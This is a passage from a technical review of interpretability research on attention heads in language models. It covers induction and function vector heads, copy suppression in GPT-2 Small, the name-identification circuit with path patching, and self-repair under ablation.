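Dropping so many tokens might have harmed copying regardless of which ones were dropped, so the researchers also trained a model that left out the same number at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. Copying therefore seems to be both what training favoured in these heads and what they do in the finished network. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. Models with a built-in copying module copied better than ordinary models but formed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15.

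This evidence doesn't show that copying is the only function of an induction head, or even its main function on ordinary text. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. On random tokens, it scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. They also tested another head on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right type. Both heads pass the test for induction heads, but that test uses only random tokens, so it doesn't measure how much of what they do on real documents is literal copying.

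### The case for the broad claim

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. One is to put a few examples of a task in the prompt, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and check whether the model answers "Cairo". This is few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues instead compared the loss at two places in a text:

average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

(They subtracted in the opposite order, but later papers usually write it this way so that a higher number means more in-context learning.) The measure doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, but it counts every way earlier text can help, including the repetition of names and phrases.

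"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the gap in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which can't place a previous-token head before an induction head, developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning.

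To get evidence beyond this correlation, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could mix information from its own position and the one before, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. One-layer models now showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier. The researchers also ablated individual heads in the small models. In those without MLP layers, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

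They rated their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations for the large models and only about 15 snapshots of each during training. It also names a plausible confound, which is that the jump in in-context learning might mark the point at which a model learns to combine layers in general. That would allow induction heads and other useful mechanisms to form together.

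They also found that the difference in loss was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, which should have raised doubts about the measure. Larger models are far better at picking up a task from examples, so if the measure is about the same for both models, it probably isn't measuring that ability.

### Function vector heads

The main revision came from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025). The paper compared induction heads with function vector heads, which two other groups had recently discovered. A function vector represents a task. For example, adding the vector for antonyms to a model's activations can make the model produce antonyms without any examples in the prompt. Function vector heads are the heads whose outputs make up these vectors.

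To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate one task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is, and replace the head's output with the average. The score is

P(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer, without the replacement)

If the replacement raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt.

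Yin and Steinhardt gave each attention head in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, an induction score and a function vector score. In seven models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function vector heads did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models, function vector heads also ranked high for induction, around the 90th to 95th percentile, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score.

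This relation can distort an ablation study, because removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations, sparing the top 2% of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function vector heads. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

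Removing function vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. The gap between function vector heads and induction heads grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two mattered about equally. In models above 345 million parameters, however, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads, though less clearly as models grew.

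Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three new models with a 3-billion-parameter design. One was an ordinary transformer, one had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one ran some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. The models that reused layers depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, so the relative importance of the two kinds of head varies with architecture as well as size.

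Redundant components can compensate for one another, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, so the small effect of removing induction heads doesn't prove that they contribute nothing to few-shot tasks. But Yin and Steinhardt showed that large models do these tasks fairly well without their induction heads as long as the best function vector heads remain, which undermines the claim that induction heads are the main mechanism.

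A defender of the broad claim could reply that function vector heads perform a more abstract kind of induction. Olsson and colleagues allowed for "fuzzy" matching between similar things, as in their translation example. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a reported correlation of 0.82 between function vector heads and "symbolic induction heads", which continue abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. It then tests the connection in Gemma 2 2B, where adding a function vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86% for ABA and from 11% to 89% for ABB.

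If the vector supplies what the symbolic induction heads normally provide, it should still work without them. With seven of these heads ablated, accuracy stayed at 89% on ABB but fell to 65% on ABA, so the vector completely replaced their contribution for the first rule and partly replaced it for the second. This supports a wider version of the broad claim, but the original evidence concerned heads that researchers had identified by literal copying, and it doesn't necessarily apply to heads that fail that test.

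Function vector heads don't all have the same effect either. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied candidate heads in three Pythia models on tasks where the prompt gives four examples of a hidden rule. Some heads supported the right answer and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case the two groups had large, opposite effects on the model's preference for the right answer, and removing both barely changed the average preference. An experimenter who only ablated both groups together could have concluded that the heads had no effect. The roles also depended on the task. One group that suppressed right answers on a rule task supported them on antonyms.

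### Copying words and meanings

Literal copying is of limited use in translation, because a word may be one token in English and three in French. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, therefore looked for heads that copy whole words. Suppose "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head's output just before the word raises the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead, the head is probably carrying more than the next token. The researchers found such heads in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and called them concept induction heads. The strongest of these overlapped little with the strongest token induction heads. When the next word was "windowpane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane", the end of the word, where models tend to gather its meaning.

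In Llama 2 7B, removing concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Removing token heads impaired only the copying of nonsense. The model could still copy a list of English words after either removal, because either set of heads can do it. Kadem and Zheng warn about this kind of redundancy. An ablation study that tested only English copying would have made both sets look unimportant.

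When the researchers removed 32 token heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased, changing "In many cases have caught myself" to "have caught myself many times". After the same treatment, Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a one-line expression. The results for Pythia were less clear.

Patching gave more direct evidence of what the concept heads carry. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to give the Chinese word for "child". Patching function vector heads between translation prompts instead changed the output language and kept the meaning. These experiments separate two contributions to translation, with concept heads supplying the meaning and function vector heads setting the task. The separation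 isn't perfect, since in both Llama models the strongest concept head was also the strongest function vector head.

### Heads that change role during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads started with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. The researchers did not see any function vector head turn into an induction head.

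Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function of function vector heads. These heads may instead perform both functions, with their induction scores falling because their attention is spread over more purposes. They consider this less likely, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still does great damage. They acknowledge that the stepping-stone account doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had high induction scores.

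Şahin and colleagues found that the HAPAX model, whose training gave little reward for induction, still developed function vector heads and that these still mattered for few-shot tasks. On 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying one, it scored 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some prompts happened to contain the right answer among their examples. With those answers excluded, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, so some of the ordinary model's success had come from copying. A strong induction stage is therefore not necessary for this kind of in-context learning, at least at this size. But HAPAX weakened induction without eliminating it, so weak induction could still have helped the function vector heads develop. Both models also did poorly on many of the tasks.

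The same experiment helps explain the abrupt jump that Olsson and colleagues saw. Measured over all tokens, the difference in loss jumped in the ordinary model and worsened in the HAPAX model. The ordinary model showed no jump at positions where copying couldn't supply the next token. The original measure had therefore mostly reflected the model learning to copy, as the narrow claim would predict.

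Heads can also stop being induction heads without becoming function vector heads. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tested every head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at ten points in training. Of the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads, only about a third were in both. Each set had only about three to six heads, so a few changes affect this fraction a lot, and in OLMo 1B heads joined but none left. In OLMoE, though, the two strongest early induction heads stopped attending so strongly to the induction target. They had put more than 150 times as much attention on it as on an average position, but by the end of training they put three times as much or less.

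Kapl and colleagues found more continuity in a model they grew by duplicating layers. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. But they traced the final heads backwards, so they would have missed any early induction heads that later lost the role. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) followed heads involved in recalling facts and also found frequent switching between general and specialised roles.

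Xu used ablation to check what the former induction heads still contributed. Some had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text, and removing them no longer affected induction. Others had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token. These still mattered for induction, because finding that copy is a step towards finding what followed it. A head can therefore fail the usual test for an induction head and still belong to the circuit that performs induction. Because a head's main function can change during training, a claim about it should include when it was measured. Head 15 in layer 7 of OLMoE was the model's strongest induction head after 20 billion tokens of training, but not at the end, although the finished model still had induction heads.

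## Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, which suppresses copying

Induction heads make a model more likely to repeat earlier text, while head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small makes it less likely. The name means head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero, and the model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Copy Suppression* that the head has one main role across the whole range of text that GPT-2 learned from. That role is to lower a word's score when earlier layers are about to predict it and it is already in the text.

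Researchers had previously seen this head only in narrow tasks, where it seemed to lower the score of the right answer. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, for example, it lowers the score of the token that an induction head raises. Copy suppression explains this behaviour, because the right answer in those tasks happens to be a repetition, whereas in ordinary text repeating an earlier word is often a mistake.

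### The three steps

When the prompt is "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers first raise the logit of "love", which already appears in the prompt. Researchers can see this by applying the logit lens to the residual stream before layer 10. The head then attends from "and" back to "love", because its query at "and" reflects the word the model is currently predicting. Finally, the head adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love". Since the probabilities must add up to 1, this makes every other word slightly more likely, including "war", even if the head has no information about "war".

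McDougall and colleagues first checked how often the head suppresses copying where it is most useful. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, which account for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if a word from the text was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three conditions. In one, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the next word is "passwords", and the head suppresses a second "Adobe".

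### Evidence from the weights

The researchers then used the weights to test the second and third steps on every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that rarely appear in text.

Researchers tested what the head writes by calculating how it would change every logit if it attended to only one token. For 84.7% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "that". One possible reason is that seeing "the" once hardly changes the chance of seeing it again, so earlier layers don't copy it and the head has nothing to suppress.

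One test of where the head attends used a query that represented the prediction of one token and compared it with the keys of all the tokens. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the predicted token itself. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so the head could simply be matching similar vectors. But the match was much weaker when the query represented the token at the current position instead of a predicted one. Unlike a duplicate-token head, this head therefore attends to tokens that match the model's prediction rather than the current token.

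Both calculations use idealised inputs. The first result holds fairly well on real text. In 78% of cases where the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. The second result holds less well, as real queries contain more than the predicted word. When the researchers removed everything else from the query, the head's attention to the relevant words often fell considerably. They don't know what the rest of the query represents.

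### How much of the head's effect is copy suppression?

The weights show that the head can suppress copying, but they don't show how much of its work on real text consists of that. To measure coverage, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from the tokens it can attend to, and the ablation changes this sum in two ways:

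- It keeps the vectors from the 5% of those tokens that the model is predicting most strongly at that point, and replaces the others with averages.
- From each remaining vector, it keeps only the part that directly lowers the score of the token the vector came from.

In the example, this would leave the head's push against "love" and almost nothing else. The researchers then compared the model's output probabilities with those of the intact model. If p is a token's probability in the intact model and q its probability after the ablation, the difference between the two distributions is

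D = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

summed over the vocabulary. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the distributions are identical. For comparison, they also replaced the head's entire direct effect on the output with its average. (The head also acts through later layers, but most of its effect on the loss is direct.) The share of the effect explained is

1 − (average D with only copy suppression left) ÷ (average D with the direct effect removed)

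On OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only where the vectors come from gave 95.2%, and restricting only what they contain gave 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect lies in what the head writes. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the output most, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect.

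The formula behind the 76.9% figure doesn't measure the share of the head's activity that is copy suppression. An example with three possible words and invented probabilities shows why.

| | war | love | hate | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Only copy suppression left | 54% | 28% | 18% | 0.0170 |
| Direct effect removed | 45% | 40% | 15% | 0.0915 |

Removing the head's direct effect raises the probability of "love" by 20 percentage points. Keeping only copy suppression raises it by 8 points, so copy suppression accounts for 60% of the head's effect on that word. The score, however, is 1 − 0.0170 ÷ 0.0915, or 81%, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the probabilities. Halving an error therefore cuts the divergence by about three quarters. By the same reasoning, a score of 76.9% means the remaining errors are typically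 about 48% (√0.231) as large as those from removing the direct effect entirely.

Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in loss. But this average lets helpful and harmful effects cancel out, and the head makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better. When the researchers averaged the size of each change, ignoring its direction, copy suppression explained 45%. They note that the loss can also change when the head shifts the score of a very unlikely word. Such shifts hardly affect KL divergence, and the ablation doesn't preserve them.

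They also ran the KL test on the other heads in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest, as expected, but many others scored above 50%, even though copy suppression isn't thought to be what they do. A score of 50% is therefore very weak evidence that a head mainly suppresses copying, and head 10.7's 76.9% is weaker evidence than it would be if the other heads had scored near zero.

### What the test leaves unexplained

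Part of the remaining quarter is probably copy suppression too. When the head attends to "prisons", the word it lowers most may be "prison". It can also suppress "Berkeley" after attending to "keley", a fragment of it. In 42% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it lowered most but wasn't first. In 90% of these cases, the token it lowered most was a closely related form, such as a plural or a capitalised version. The ablation keeps only the effect on the exact token, so it counts much of this as unexplained. McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" may be a better description.

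A larger gap is in explaining when the head acts. The 76.9% test uses the head's actual attention weights, so it doesn't check whether the account can explain why the head attended strongly to "love" on one occasion and weakly on another. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the attention from the strength of each word's prediction alone, and the share explained fell to 25%. It rose to 61% when they included related word forms and fitted a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary, but this required tens of thousands of adjustable parameters.

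They looked at the worst failures of this improved version, 57 cases out of 6,000. In 39 of them, the head had attended most to a capitalised word. This suggests that the calculation was missing instances of copy suppression, perhaps because names are especially likely to be copied, rather than that the head was doing an entirely different job. Still, they accept that other functions could account for some of the gap.

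An average can also hide a function that is rare but important when it occurs. Suppose the head does something unrelated on one token in 10,000, and its effect there is 100 times its usual size. Those tokens would contribute about 1% of the head's total effect, so the score would be nearly the same whether or not the description covered them. The exclusive claim would then be false, though the positive claim would still hold. If the rare function applied to a construction in computer code, for example, it might account for most of the head's effect in a collection of programs.

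McDougall and colleagues offer only tentative explanations for why the head developed. Removing its direct effect turns the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident, so the head may have developed because it curbs confidence, as the entropy neurons may have. It may instead have developed to correct indiscriminate copying by earlier layers. Or it may compensate for the model's use of one matrix for both input and output, which could make the model too likely to repeat the current word. But the Pythia models, which use separate matrices, also have heads that suppress copying, though more weakly.

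### The other heads of GPT-2 Small

To find out how typical such a head is, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads of the same model. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on the outputs of its 12 heads placed side by side. Each learned feature is then a long vector made of 12 slices, one per head. If dⱼ is the slice for head j, the share of the feature that belongs to head k is

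|dₖ| ÷ Σⱼ |dⱼ|

where the bars stand for a vector's length. For every head, one of the researchers examined the ten features with the highest shares, looking at the texts that activated them and the words they promoted, and judged whether they had a common theme.

| The head's top ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
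| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More varied | 118 | 81.9% |

Head 8.1, whose features all involve copying prepositions, is one of the 14 candidates for having a single role. From the other 130 heads, Kissane and colleagues concluded that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic. They directly tested one of these, head 10.2. Its features suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text (as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8") and also helps complete web addresses. They wrote prompts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Removing 10.2 harmed performance the most on both tasks.

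The 90% figure concerns whether a head has only one role. The survey weights the ten features equally, regardless of how often each is active or how much it changes the output. A head that owed 95% of its effect to one role could therefore still count as polysemantic because of a few minor features. The researchers point out that the method can also make a head look more specialized than it is, because all ten features may come from its most conspicuous role.

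The result also depends on how broadly the person grouping the features defines a role. All ten features of head 5.10 promote words that suit the current topic, but the topics are unrelated, so the head was counted as polysemantic. The researchers say one could equally well call it a general "context" head.

This grouping can be hard for a head like 10.7, whose rule applies to almost any word, because a sparse autoencoder tends to learn a separate feature for each word. For induction, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each predict one particular token. They also found a feature in layer 10 that suppresses a word that appears in the text, and traced it mainly to head 10.7, but they left 10.7 off their list of notable heads. They suspect that their autoencoders for the last layers also miss some features of heads that suppress names. A survey of this kind could easily overlook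 a head with a well-supported main function, so 9.7% is not an estimate of the share of heads that have one.

### Successor heads

Successor heads have the unusually simple function of turning an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "2" into "3" or "Wednesday" into "Thursday". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) looked for them in an 18-layer model using numbers, letters, days and months. As with head 10.7, the researchers calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended to a given item. For the best head, the correct successor ranked first among all these items about 80% of the time. The second-best head was correct about 60% of the time, and its mistakes were usually items of a similar kind, such as another number or another month.

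To check that these heads matter, Anthropic ablated each one while the model continued sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5". The three heads that scored best on their weights ranked first, third and fifth by how much damage removing them caused. This confirms that they help the model count, but the test used only ordered lists. The researchers left open how the heads behave in prose, where a text might mention Monday and later "the next day, Tuesday". Succession is an established function of these heads, but showing that it is their main one would take a coverage test like the one for head 10.7.

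### Inspecting heads with HeadVis

By 2026, researchers had better tools for studying a head over a wide range of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that displays a head's attention across many documents. The tool can also break each attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, using a method from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). Neuronpedia made HeadVis available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

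Luger and colleagues used HeadVis on Claude Haiku 3.5, starting with heads that earlier studies had labelled using a single task. One was a "line width" head, which attends from one line break to the previous one and helps the model track line length. On ordinary text, it also attends between the two parts of a year (the model reads 1776 as "1" and "776") and between the pieces of long words. These three behaviours covered most of the examples, and the head's internal activations fell into three matching clusters. The description of the year behaviour was still slightly wrong. When the researchers tried one year after another in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that nothing in the examples had suggested.

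An "answer selection" head turned out to be broader than its label in a different way. Researchers found it copying the right letter in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such questions. It seems to find and copy whatever earlier content is relevant to what the model is about to write, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single function, but say their description is too vague to test. By contrast, McDougall's team described copy suppression precisely enough to write an ablation that preserved only that function.

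For another head, the researchers had a precise rule but couldn't say how much of the head's behavior it covered. They wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But in the documents that activate the head most, many examples didn't clearly fit the rule, and some weren't about places at all. The rule could therefore be a small part of what the head does, even though it held in 98% of the prompts written to test it.

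Polysemanticity also has different implications for heads than for neurons. A neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need other neurons' outputs to distinguish between its triggers. A head can write different vectors for different jobs, which later layers can distinguish from the head's output alone. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without any superposition, although they haven't established whether this is true of the line width head.

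*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) points out that several heads may also carry out one function together, in which case no single head's behaviour would reveal it. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed case in a real language model where the individual heads make no sense on their own. In GPT-2 Small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 share copy suppression, but each can be understood on its own. When researchers ablate head 10.7, head 11.10 often suppresses the repeated word instead.

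## The heads that pick out the right name in GPT-2 Small

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also belong to the most studied circuit in any language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small picks the right name to complete a sentence. In a typical prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary" and the most likely mistake is "John". The paper attributes the choice to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which together find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

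They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. These figures compare only the two names, and the right name's average probability was 49% because words other than names can also come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the model on this task, presumably because it counts a sentence as correct only if the right name is the top prediction.

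### Path patching

Path patching measures how one head affects the output, or another head, without going through any heads in between. It needs a second prompt in which no name is repeated, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". To test the connection from a sending head to a later receiver, the researchers run the model four times:

1. They run the three-name prompt and save every activation.
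2. They do the same with the original prompt.
3. They run the original prompt again and hold every head at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name prompt. The MLP layers work as usual. The researchers record what now reaches the receiver.
4. They run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally.

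If the logit difference falls in the last run, the connection was carrying information needed for the task. In ordinary activation patching, the change could also spread through other heads, so the result wouldn't show which route mattered.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Patching the direct connections from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the output lowered the logit difference most, while patching those from 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then looked for heads that affect the queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, found four in layers 7 and 8, and repeated the process back to the early layers.

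### From "John" to "Mary"

The search produced seven classes of head. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Marks "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it came before |
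| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies | Mostly raises "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

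On a repeated sequence, an induction head at the second "John" would promote "went", the word that followed the first "John". In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use its output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens, but this role shows that a head's best-known function may not be what it contributes to a particular task.

At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention on the second "John" and pass the signal on to the name movers' queries. The name movers then put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that the name movers copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers used the weights to calculate what each head would write for a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for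 an average head.

The S-inhibition heads could be conveying "avoid the word John" or "avoid the position where John appeared". To separate these, Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from a sentence with the same layout but different names, and patched them into the original. This left only the position information correct, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they instead kept the right name but reversed the position, the difference fell to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Position therefore matters more than the name.

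### Three tests

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit as a whole. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over three-name prompts. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps whatever the prompts share, such as the fact that a name would fit. They left all the MLP layers intact, although the model can't do the task without those after the first.

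The first test is faithfulness. Run alone, the circuit had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87%.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. Each is perfectly faithful alone, but an account of only one would be incomplete. The test of completeness therefore removes the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model, and compares what remains:

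|F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. In the example, removing the known circuit leaves nothing of the account, but the model still works, so the gap is large.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of head. But a search that chose heads one at a time to widen the gap found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious meaning. So the circuit is incomplete, and it isn't clear what is missing.

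Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make the circuit's performance depend on that head. All 26 heads passed, but the test is fairly lenient, since the smallest contributions were about 1% of the original logit difference.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the negative and backup name movers and the weaker duplicate-token and induction heads. This circuit fell only 0.1 short of the full model. The 26-head circuit did better on completeness when random subsets or whole classes of heads were removed, though the search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. A faithfulness of 87% is therefore weak evidence that these are the right 26 heads.

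The account of the circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model detects repeated names, mentioning Mary twice should make it favor the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the wrong name had the higher logit from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

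### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now supplied the right name, and the researchers identified the eight backup name movers among them. The negative name movers also pushed less strongly against "Mary", as expected of heads that suppress a word when earlier layers predict it. The 5% drop therefore understates how much the name movers matter in the intact model, where they are the largest direct contributors to the answer.

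Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this compensation as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3, so the ablation understates the head's direct contribution by 60%.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so would favor models with spare components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same thing in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers one at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts. When they ablated a middle layer, the rest of the network restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer's direct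 effect and the compensation for losing it were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where they shared 92% of their variance.

Part of the compensation came from later attention layers that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token and now lowered it less. This second part isn't repair in the usual sense, because removing a head also removes any cancellation of its output. If an MLP layer always cancels 70% of what a head writes, removing the head changes the output by only 30% of the head's direct effect.

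Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models on general text, using a million tokens for the smaller models. Ablating many of the later-layer heads triggered some self-repair, but the amount varied too much from token to token to be described by a simple percentage. Sometimes the rest of the network overcompensated, and the prediction improved.

Some of the repair happens without any other component responding. A head's output often points the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the vector, and the final normalisation divides what is left by a smaller number. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but call the figure a rough guide. The effect also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor fell on 91% of the tokens examined when they replaced the head's output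 with one from unrelated text, and on all of them when they set it to zero.

They also found individual neurons that did much of the repairing. In Llama 7B, the most important neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons mattered most depended on the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

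"Backup" is therefore a doubtful name for the eight heads' function. Models don't lose heads in normal use, so it isn't obvious why training would produce backups. Rushing and Nanda saw the backup heads move names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated. They could also make these heads move names by giving them the residual stream that the earlier name movers receive. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal and that, in Wang and colleagues' sentences, the earlier heads remove it once they have supplied the name. If so, the backup heads are name movers that usually do little because the signal has already been removed.

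In some newer models, cancellation is part of normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 would mean they were unrelated. The later layer also adjusts its correction to the strength of the earlier contribution, so ablating the earlier layer should remove some of the correction too. The paper did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads. In models that do have it, a component's direct effect overstates how much of its output survives.

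Self-repair hampers the search for circuits less than you might expect from these figures. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out when the model partly compensates for their removal. But heads near the cutoff may be wrongly included or excluded.

### The circuit on changed prompts

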